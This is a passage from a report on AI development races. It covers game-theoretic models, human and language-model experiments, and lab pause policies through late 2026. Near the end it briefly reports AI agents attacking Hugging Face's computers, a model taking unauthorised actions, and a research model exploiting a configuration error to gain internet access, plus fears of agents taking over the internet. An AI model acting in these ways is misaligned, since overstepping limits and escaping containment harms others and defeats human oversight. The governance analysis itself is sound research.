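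In the first row of the table, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. This is an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information when μ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

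"Racing to the Precipice" suggested in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance of where they stood, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs that can compare their models on the same tests know much more about their position.

### Why luck changes the answer

Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2024) study the same three settings but let luck affect who wins. They confirm that the race is at least as safe when nobody knows any capabilities as when each state knows only its own. But they find that making all capabilities public is usually safer than keeping them private, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage in score makes victory very likely.

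The difference is easiest to see when two states are exactly level and know it. In Armstrong's game, the slightest cut in safety wins the race, so both keep cutting until they take no care at all. If luck matters, a small cut improves a state's odds only slightly. The formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use for the odds implies that each state chooses a safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1, where m is the decisiveness and e is the enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, this gives:

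| Chance of winning with a score advantage of 0.1 | Safety level when two states are level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0% |
| 65% | 0.67 | 33% |
| 73% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 88% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The bottom row is Armstrong's game, and a modest amount of luck makes the race much safer.

Luck helps less when each state knows only its own capabilities. The stronger state is then usually well ahead, so a little luck hardly changes its chance of winning, and neither state has much reason to become more careful. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, private information is the most dangerous until m reaches 6, the point at which a score advantage of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning. Above that, public information is the most dangerous.

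They expect races to become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the Americans could forecast quite accurately how long a bomb would take to build. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing capabilities could help early in the race and do harm near the end.

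Emery-Xu and colleagues also match historical races to their predictions. In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The Americans couldn't check this, and their mistaken belief in a Soviet lead made them build faster. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. A firm that tries to discourage its rivals by appearing to be far ahead could also make them speed up.

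Their example of a close race with public capabilities is the Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik, which the United States followed with its own satellite four months later. For a close race with private capabilities, they use South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to build their own.

These examples are weak evidence for the model. Each combination of gap and secrecy has only one case. Khrushchev's boast and the Sputnik launch came in the same month and involved the same two countries, so their effects are hard to separate. The examples also concern what states knew about each other's capabilities, and none shows how a state responded when its rival was visibly careful.

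### Has the careful firm found a danger?

A pause can also tell a rival something about the technology. The numbers that follow are an illustration, not a result from the literature.

Suppose a rival thinks a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If the rival races, it gains 1 when the technology is safe and loses 0.8 when the technology is dangerous. If it stays out, it gets 0. The expected value of racing is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.1, so the rival races.

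Now another firm runs a private test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and pauses only if the test indicates danger. When the rival sees the pause, it raises its estimate of the chance of danger from 50% to 80%. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or −0.44, so the rival stays out. If the rival knew that the firm would have paused on principle whatever the test showed, it would learn nothing about the danger from the pause, and racing would still be worth +0.1.

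Usually the rival won't be sure why the firm paused. Let q be the probability it gives to a pause on principle. After seeing the pause, it should put the chance of danger at (0.8 + 0.2q)/(1 + q). Racing is worthwhile only if q is above about 69%. At a q of 50%, the chance of danger is 60% and racing is worth −0.08. Even a firm known for caution on principle can therefore deter a rival by pausing, if the rival thinks it likely enough that the firm has learned something.

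A rival also learns something when a firm known to run such tests doesn't pause. The rival then puts the chance of danger at only 20%, and racing is worth +0.64.

Several things could weaken a pause's deterrent effect. If the rival ran its own equally accurate, independent test and found no danger, the two results would cancel out and the rival would race. The rival might also decide that the danger was specific to the other firm's methods. When a lab pauses because its model deceived its testers, a rival learns most if both labs train their models in similar ways.

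The warning deters the rival only if the rival also believes that it can avoid some of the danger by staying out. Suppose it thinks that a third developer will build the technology anyway and that it would lose 0.8 in a disaster whether or not it had raced. Racing still offers a 20% chance of gaining 1, so the rival races despite the warning.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a stronger version of this result. In its model, making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter firms, and it widens the range of conditions under which they deploy AI at an expected loss. Making each firm liable for the harm it causes would deter them if the liability were large enough, because a firm could avoid the liability by not deploying.

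### When a rival's failure is bad news

Economists have studied a similar inference in innovation races, where firms learn from one another whether an invention is possible. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, considers a firm that sees its rival complete an intermediate stage of a project. The rival's success puts the firm further behind, but the firm also learns that the project may be easier than it thought.

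*Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) shows that firms become more pessimistic as time passes without an invention, so they invest less and may leave the race.

Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019), in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, find that this pessimism sets in faster when progress is public. Suppose two teams think a project has a 50% chance of being feasible and that, if it is, each has a 50% chance of completing the first stage within a year. If they can see each other's results and neither has succeeded after a year, they should lower their estimate of the project's feasibility to 20%. A team that could see only its own failure would lower its estimate to about a third.

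Bimpikis and colleagues recommend that a contest organiser who wants an invention hide progress for a while so that teams don't give up. In a dangerous race, the aim might instead be to get labs to give up. Making every lab's lack of progress visible could then help, at least while it is uncertain whether the technology will work.

The closest parallel to a pause is a rival's exit. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms that each have some private evidence about whether an invention is feasible and can see only whether the other is still trying. As long as its rival stays, a firm assumes that the rival's evidence is fairly good. When the rival quits, the firm learns that the evidence was worse than it had assumed. If the firm was already close to quitting, it leaves at once and wishes it had left earlier. The paper calls this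 the "survivor's curse". But a firm with much better evidence of its own carries on.

This supports the idea that one firm's caution can make another hold back, but the analogy with AI has limits. The bad news in these models is that an invention may not work, not that it may work and cause a disaster. Moscarini and Squintani also model exits as permanent. They think competitors are unlikely to notice a temporary suspension. Even if a rival did notice one, it would be weaker evidence than closing a laboratory, since the firm could easily resume.

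A lab may also slow down for reasons that have little to do with danger or feasibility. It may be short of chips or money and describe the delay as a safety measure. A rival that knew the true reason would learn that the lab was slow but would learn nothing about the technology.

### Will it hold back whatever others do?

If a developer commits to caution unconditionally, its rival no longer has to fear retaliation. In the earlier constant-hazard-rate example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two evenly matched firms each got 0.4 from pacing together and 0.3448 from racing each other.

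Suppose one firm would keep pacing even if its rival raced. Under Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula, racing is then worth about 0.417 to the rival, because it faces the same danger as in a mutual race but its competitor grows more slowly. That is slightly more than the 0.4 it would get from pacing, so the rival races.

If the rival thinks there is at least a 23% chance that the careful firm would immediately race back, it does better by continuing to pace. A developer that wants to show its caution safely should therefore avoid promising never to speed up. In this example, the most helpful promise is to stay careful only as long as its rival does.

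There is also a case for unconditional restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if one side refrains from racing, its opponents become substantially less likely to race, and that racing can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. This makes sense if the opponent mainly fears being dominated, because a promise of restraint would reduce that fear. But the firm in the example races for profit, so the promise just removes a reason for it to hold back.

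### Would a firm pretend to have found a danger?

If a pause can stop a rival by suggesting danger, a firm may be tempted to fake one. Suppose the firm in the illustration finds no sign of danger. Racing is then worth +0.64 to it, and it would like its rival to stay out. It loses almost nothing by issuing a warning. A rival that expects the firm to issue a warning whatever its test showed should ignore the warning and race.

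A pause is more convincing because the firm gives up something valuable. But a firm gives up little by pausing if it was likely to lose anyway or can continue its work in secret, and such firms have the strongest reason to pretend to see danger. A pause would be much better evidence of danger if the firm were the clear leader and outsiders could confirm that its research had stopped.

A firm that fakes its pauses is, to the rival, like one that pauses on principle, because neither pause depends on the test, so the same 69% threshold applies. If the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the firm would fake a pause, it still stays out, and a firm with a good reputation could get away with deceiving it at least once.

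A firm could more easily exaggerate evidence of danger than invent it. If its test were right only 55% of the time, an honest report of danger would leave racing worth +0.01 to the rival, but claiming 80% accuracy would be enough to stop the rival from racing. The firm might exaggerate out of greed, or because it sincerely fears a disaster and thinks its rival ignores the harm to everyone else. Since a greedy firm and a worried one both have reason to overstate the danger, the rival would do well to ask for the test itself and run it on its own models.

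A firm is less tempted to exaggerate a danger if the warning also makes the technology sound powerful. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) says that talk of existential risk can benefit technology companies by making their products seem sophisticated, giving executives more influence over regulation and attracting investment, which can fuel global races. A firm that used such warnings to slow its rivals might instead help them raise money. By Choi's reasoning, a rival might also take an alarming test result as proof that a breakthrough was within reach.

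*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions how much of this influence comes from talk of danger. It argues that technology executives are prominent mainly because they already have power and resources, and that talk of existential risk strengthens the case for regulating their companies now. If so, a firm that exaggerated a danger to hold back its rivals might bring the same restrictions on itself. It would gain the most if the rules fell mainly on its competitors, for example because it had already finished the work that a pause would forbid.

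## What do people and language models do when they see a safe rival?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival technology companies. Participants took fewer risks after seeing their rival make a safe move than after a risky one, so caution alone did not seem to provoke overtaking. They still took a risk about half the time after a safe move. No participant faced a rival that was both more capable from the start and consistently careful. Language models playing the same game behaved too differently from one another for a single description to fit them all.

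The experiment is based on an older model of a repeated race, which shows when it pays to return a rival's caution.

### When does it pay to copy a careful rival?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers who compete over many rounds and choose in each one whether to be Safe or Unsafe. Being Safe costs 1 per round. Being Unsafe costs nothing and, in the paper's main examples, makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. The two share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed, so after costs, two Safe developers earn 1 each and two Unsafe developers earn 2 each. If only one is Unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its rival earns 0.6.

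The first developer to finish also wins a large prize, which the two split if they finish together. An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The calculations below leave out the chance that customers catch an unsafe developer.

Han and colleagues compare three strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and conditionally safe, which starts Safe and then copies whatever the rival did in the previous round. In a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs, those who earn less tend to imitate those who earn more, so successful strategies spread.

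The table shows the average payoff per round when an always-unsafe developer has a 60% chance of a setback and the prize is worth 10,000.

| Strategy and opponent | Prize is 100 rounds away | Prize is a million rounds away |
|---|---|---|
| Copier meets copier | 51 | 1.0 |
| Copier meets always Unsafe | 2 | 2.0 |
| Always Unsafe meets copier | 61 | 0.8 |
| Always Unsafe meets always Unsafe | 31 | 0.8 |

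When the prize is near, a copier loses it to an unsafe rival in the first round. The rival gets ahead while the copier plays Safe, and the copier then moves at the same speed, so it never catches up. Against an opponent equally likely to be a copier or an unsafe developer, a copier earns about 26 per round and an unsafe developer about 46.

When the prize is a million rounds away, the same head start hardly matters, because developers earn almost all their money before reaching the prize. Two copiers stay Safe and earn 1 per round without risk. Two unsafe developers would earn 2 per round, but they would lose it 60% of the time.

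When the prize is near, caution spreads only if the risk of a setback from unsafe development is above 1 − 1/(3v), where v is an unsafe developer's speed relative to a Safe developer's. If v is 1.5, the threshold is 78%. It follows from what each developer wins against an even mix of opponents. A careful developer wins half the prize half the time, or a quarter on average. Without a setback, an unsafe developer wins the whole prize half the time and half of it otherwise, or three quarters on average, and finishes v times as fast. Han and colleagues find the same threshold for copiers and for developers that are always Safe.

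When the risk is above 33%, developers all do better if everyone is Safe than if everyone is Unsafe. Between 33% and 78%, imitation therefore leaves them all worse off. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a Safe developer is more likely to meet at least one Unsafe rival.

For a distant prize, copying spreads once the risk is above 25%, while always being Safe spreads only above 64%. However, the model favors copiers by assigning them no risk when they meet an unsafe rival, even though they are then Unsafe themselves in every round after the first. If they bore the same risk as the rival, the threshold for copying would be 50%.

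None of the three strategies takes more risk *because* a rival is careful. An always-unsafe developer may pass a careful one, but it would make the same choices against any rival. The model can therefore show whether a strategy of matching a rival's caution survives, but it doesn't include the response that would make visible caution backfire. The follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, drops copying, so its developers don't respond to their rivals' previous moves at all. It finds that unsafe development is less common when a few developers have many more competitors than the rest.

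### The same race with real people

Fernández Domingos and Han used the model's round payoffs in a short race. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and their main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The players then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk.

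Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split it. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. A player who had always been Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group. A player who had been Unsafe half the time had half that chance.

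A player certain that the rival would always play Safe could beat it with a single Unsafe move. The table shows the expected payoffs of three strategies against such a rival in a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules.

| Maximum risk | Always Safe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

Even when the maximum risk is 90%, making one Unsafe move in nine rounds creates only a 10% chance of a setback, and it lets a player win the whole prize instead of sharing it. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that an always-safe strategy is therefore never an equilibrium in their version of the model. A rival that can retaliate is harder to exploit because, unless the race ends first, it can respond with its own Unsafe move, much like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model that threaten to start racing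 again.

The game therefore gives people a strong reason to overtake a rival they expect to stay careful, and a weaker reason to overtake one that might fight back.

### Did people return caution or exploit it?

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. The results supported neither. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

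Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. People in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time, but this may not show that they cared about risk, because the researchers recruited them later and 69% came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the researchers found no significant difference between the three groups.

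They then looked for other patterns, so the remaining findings are exploratory. Searching data for patterns is more likely to produce a chance finding than testing a single prediction made in advance.

People's clearest tendency was to do what their rival had just done. In the most detailed regression, an Unsafe move by the rival had a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002). This means that if a player who had just played Safe had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival played Safe, the chance would be about 65% after the rival played Unsafe. If a rival's caution usually tempted people to overtake, we would expect a negative coefficient.

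The size of the effect is less certain. The analysis the researchers registered in advance also allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. In that analysis the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), which would raise a 50% chance to only 57%. Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs. But a pair might be reckless throughout because the players kept copying each other, in which case the smaller figure would understate the effect.

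A cleaner test would use only the second round. The researchers matched players at random, and a player's first move could not depend on the rival's, so any link between one player's first move and the rival's second move would almost certainly be a reaction. The published regressions instead combine all rounds from the second on. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these results don't show that the action in one round caused the action in the next.

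One of the simpler regressions, combined with the overall Unsafe rate of 58%, implies that people chose Unsafe roughly 46% of the time after a rival's Safe move and 67% of the time after an Unsafe one, so they answered caution with caution only a little more than half the time.

The registered analysis is less encouraging. We used its coefficients to estimate what an average participant would do next when the two players were level.

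| What the player did last | What the rival did last | Chance that the player now chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 62% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 69% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 47% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61% |

In the first row, both players have just played Safe and neither is ahead, so a player who switches to Unsafe would take the lead if the rival played Safe again. By this estimate, people played Unsafe more than half the time in that situation. The estimate could easily be too high, because it depends heavily on how the analysis treats a player's own last move, which had no clear effect in the main regressions. Still, a rival's caution seems to have reduced risk-taking without coming close to ending it.

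Some of these Unsafe moves were probably not attempts to overtake, because Unsafe earned 1.4 more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival did. People may also have copied their rival's last move out of habit, not because they worked out that it suited an AI race. Copying is among the strategies that researchers most often find in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where no one is racing.

### What if the safe rival is ahead?

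The theory of overtaking is mainly about a laggard and a careful leader, so how people behaved when they were behind matters more than the average response. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that falling behind drives people to take risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for copying.

In their most detailed regression, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). This estimate applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. When they left out each player's first move, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113).

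For a player who had just been Unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite, and being a step ahead raised the odds of another Unsafe move by about a fifth. This may be because some people kept taking risks whatever happened, and so were usually in front. In the simpler regressions, which estimate a single effect for all situations, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play, though not significantly. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people take risks to catch up, but it doesn't show that they do so in general.

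We can use the detailed regression to compare a safe rival that is ahead with one that is level. Suppose a player has just been Safe and has a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next when the rival was also Safe and the two are level. That chance rises to about 54% if the same Safe rival is half a step ahead, and to about 66% if the rival is half a step ahead and has just been Unsafe. Players therefore took fewer risks against a leading rival when its last move was Safe, but slightly more than against a Safe rival that was level.

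This is the closest the experiment comes to a leader that visibly slows down, but it isn't close enough to test overtaking. Both players started level and had the same two speeds, so a rival could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often. Anyone who saw a leading player choose Safe had therefore already seen that player take risks. The experiment doesn't include a developer who has been careful throughout and leads because of better research or more chips.

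How a rival got ahead could affect the response in either direction. A participant might see a rival that took risks to get ahead as an opponent to beat, even after it became careful, and might be kinder to one that had earned its lead. But a rival that had always been Safe might seem less likely to retaliate, and so more tempting to pass. An experiment could separate these cases by giving one player a head start. Varying the size of the head start would also show whether a player gives up when it is far behind, as Stafford and colleagues predict.

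### Language models played by different rules

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each of the three levels of risk. As in the human experiment, neither player saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

To find out what best predicted each language model's Unsafe moves, the researchers trained a separate statistical model on each set of players, using the player's last move, the rival's last move, the gap between them, the level of risk and the round number. The last column below shows which of these the predictions relied on most and its share of the total.

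| Players | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Most useful predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Rival's last move (43%) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Gap between the players (33%) |
| Humans | 56% | Rival's last move (48%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Level of risk (35%) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move (34%) |
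| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk (40%) |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its choices had little to do with its rival's last move. Claude Sonnet 5 was much more careful than people, but its rival's last move predicted its choices about as well as it did people's. So two players can take the same number of risks and still respond very differently to a careful rival.

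The shares show how much a predictor mattered but not whether its effect was positive or negative. A model that became reckless whenever its rival was careful could have the same share as one that copied its rival. The regressions show that the link was positive for people, but Pham and colleagues report that several of the models' links were weak, negative or impossible to estimate reliably. The predictions for people were right only 54% of the time when the researchers gave Safe and Unsafe choices equal weight, compared with 50% for guessing.

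Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every low-risk decision that the researchers analysed and in almost no high-risk one. Because both players were copies of the same model, they nearly always made the same move, so the rival's last move gave little information beyond the level of risk. Pham and colleagues therefore don't count the 43% as evidence that the model was responding to its rival. A better test would pair each model with a scripted opponent that was always Safe, and then with one that was always Unsafe.

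The models also differed in how they responded to the risk of a setback. As the maximum risk rose from 10% to 90%, Gemini-3-Flash played Unsafe less often, falling from 100% to 54% of the time, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15%. Neither matched the standard evolutionary version of the game, which predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. People didn't match it either, and played Unsafe more than half the time even at the highest risk.

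People also played in more varied ways than the language models, a difference the paper's title refers to. The researchers sorted the players' first five rounds into groups of similar games and found eleven common patterns, all of which appeared in people's games. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. A developer that relied on one language model to decide how to respond to rivals might therefore be more predictable than a human manager, but only to rivals that knew which model it was using.

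They would also need to know its instructions. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitudes to risk, measured before the race, had almost no correlation with how they played (−0.015).

### More than one rival

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. With more rivals, a player learns less about the race from one rival's Safe move, because another may be racing ahead.

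| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano: Unsafe moves | GPT-5.4-nano: Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

The number of players made no consistent difference. However, the researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. The results therefore don't show whether Han and colleagues were right that more competitors make caution harder to sustain.

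When the instructions did not mention an attitude to risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was in front or tied for first, and 33% of the time when it was last. In a race where everyone has been Safe, all the players are tied for first, so these races add many Safe moves to the first figure and none to the second. The difference therefore may not be a response to falling behind. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position.

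When the instructions described a risk-taking executive, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe on 63% of its moves when in front and 50% when in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that players that had already taken more risks were more likely to be in front, so they don't treat either pattern as proof that a model's position changed its behaviour.

### Did the models understand the game?

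A language model can choose a valid move without understanding the race, so Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time.

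Its choices also depended on how the researchers described the game. When they showed it the consequences of each move, its Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. When they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game changed its behaviour under only one of the two letter assignments.

The seven main models weren't necessarily equally confused, and the stronger ones may have followed the game well. But without the same test for each of them, we can't tell whether GPT-5-nano's safe choices came from weighing the risk or from a bias towards the word "Safe". Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models, instructions and settings they used.

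### How far do the results apply to AI developers?

The biggest difference from most of the theory is that a setback in these experiments harmed only the player who suffered it, rather than everyone. A rival's caution therefore did not make participants any safer, which removed one good reason to welcome it. This design also removed the temptation in Armstrong and colleagues' game, where overtaking a careful leader is attractive because the prize will probably survive. Participants could still treat a rival's caution as a friendly gesture or a chance to get ahead.

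Losing also protected a player from harm, whereas an AI developer could not escape a global disaster by coming second. If the maximum risk is 90% and a copier meets an always-unsafe rival in a nine-round race, the copier finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units. The winner can expect only 11.8, because it will probably lose everything. A participant who understood this might have been careful in order to lose.

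Han and colleagues examined shared risk in their original model. When the prize is near, shared risk makes little difference, because a careful developer that meets an unsafe one has little to lose anyway. When the prize is distant and a rival's disaster also destroys everything the careful developer has earned, caution is harder to sustain, because a developer's own care protects it less. The risk must be above 50% rather than 25% for copying to spread, and above 74% rather than 64% for always being Safe to spread. If people reason in the same way, they might reciprocate a rival's caution less often under shared risk than they did in the experiment.

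Neither study included players who could not see their rivals' moves. The experiment can therefore compare a visible Safe move with a visible Unsafe one, but it can't show whether a careful player would have been better off hiding its caution.

The races averaged fewer than ten rounds, and the £2 prize, though small, was worth far more than anything a player could earn along the way. In Han and colleagues' terms, the prize was therefore fairly near, and copying should have been hard to sustain at the two lower levels of risk, but people copied their rivals anyway. They might copy less if billions of dollars were at stake, or more if they knew their rivals and expected to deal with them for years. Company executives also answer to investors and employees, who may not let them return a competitor's restraint.

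## Have AI developers sped up when a rival visibly held back?

As of early December 2026, no known episode clearly shows an AI developer taking more risk because a rival was being careful. In most of the few episodes that at first appear to fit, the developer didn't know about the rival's caution, had made its plans too early to be reacting to it, or was worried about someone else's speed.

An episode counts only if it meets four conditions. One developer must hold back for safety, and another must know this before deciding what to do. The second developer must then take more risk than it otherwise would have, perhaps by shortening its tests or releasing earlier. It must also do so because of the first developer's caution, rather than because of an investor's deadline or a third company's new model.

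Outsiders can rarely check the last two conditions. If a lab releases a model while its rival is pausing, it may have finished the model months earlier and tested it as thoroughly as usual. Looking at who ends up ahead doesn't help much either, because a lab that stops for a month loses ground even if its rival carries on as usual.

### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022

The best-known possible example is the release of ChatGPT. Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but gave the public very little access to it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Google's executives had told staff that the company was moving more cautiously than a small start-up would because it had more reputation to lose.

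Google was therefore holding back, though partly to protect its reputation, and OpenAI could see this. But OpenAI seems to have hurried because its executives feared rivals would release chatbots first, as The New York Times reported in February 2023. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that they had heard Anthropic was working on one. If OpenAI had expected its rivals to stay cautious, it could have taken its time.

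Anthropic did have a chatbot, and wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. Anthropic published this only after ChatGPT was out. If The Atlantic's report is right, OpenAI had some idea of what Anthropic was building but probably didn't know that Anthropic was holding it back. OpenAI might have hurried less if it had known, much as the laggard in the earlier calculations cuts safety less when it can see how careful the leader is.

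Google then sped up, announcing its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. This is the clearest change of pace in this episode, and it was a response to a rival moving quickly.

### Do company policies punish recklessness or exploit care?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since put in writing how a rival's behaviour can affect their own safety rules. When OpenAI announced the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how it handles AI that could cause severe harm, it said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

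This clause applies only after another developer has been careless, so a careful rival can't trigger it. Suppose OpenAI's safety level is 0.8 and a rival releases a dangerous system at 0.4. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival's safeguards, OpenAI could drop to 0.5 but not to 0.3, so it would still be safer than its rival. Two companies with the same clause couldn't drive each other below 0.4, since neither could go lower than the other.

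The clause still drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported the day after the new version came out. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and one company's lapse could become an excuse for another's. In Polborn's model, every player wants to relax its restrictions to the level of the least careful one, and OpenAI's clause would let it go part of the way.

Anthropic changed its policy more drastically. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its AI reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced this commitment. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if capabilities far outstripped safety research, and that a board member described the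 old approach as tying the company to the mast.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. He was complaining about fast rivals, so this isn't a case of a developer speeding up because a rival held back either. The new policy commits Anthropic to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. If Anthropic keeps to this, it should become more careful when a rival does.

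According to press accounts of the change, Anthropic would also no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. That would be sensible in Armstrong and colleagues' game, but it would rule out a slowdown by a leader that is barely ahead, which is the easiest kind in Fudenberg and Koh's example.

### The pauses of August and September

Developers began to hold back publicly in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its most advanced training and was moving resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

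About two weeks after OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic, which could have used that time to get ahead, revealed that it had also stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. But the evidence doesn't show that Anthropic was responding to OpenAI's restraint. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the decision to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic revealed its pause of several weeks at the start of September, so the pause may well have begun before OpenAI announced its own.

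On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position gives up less by slowing its training, because it can use the freed chips to serve customers.

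The next day, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that the whole industry slow down. He proposed this because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that had attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, but he wasn't asking them to halt training.

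His plan had three steps. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what its employees have, and governments should require other companies to do the same. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis and Elon Musk had also expressed support and that OpenAI would let independent evaluators in too.

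OpenAI began a second pause eight days after the essay. It stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its defences, after a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

These decisions followed Amodei's appeal, but OpenAI had strong reasons of its own for both. Several labs that have frightening incidents in the same summer may all become more careful without responding to each other's caution.

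### What did OpenAI agree to match?

OpenAI's promise about evaluators is the closest example on record of a developer visibly reciprocating a rival's caution, but hosting evaluators slows a company only a little. The company has to provide laptops, office space and some staff time, and it may face embarrassing reports. We can't infer from the promise whether OpenAI would do the same if a rival halved the pace of its research.

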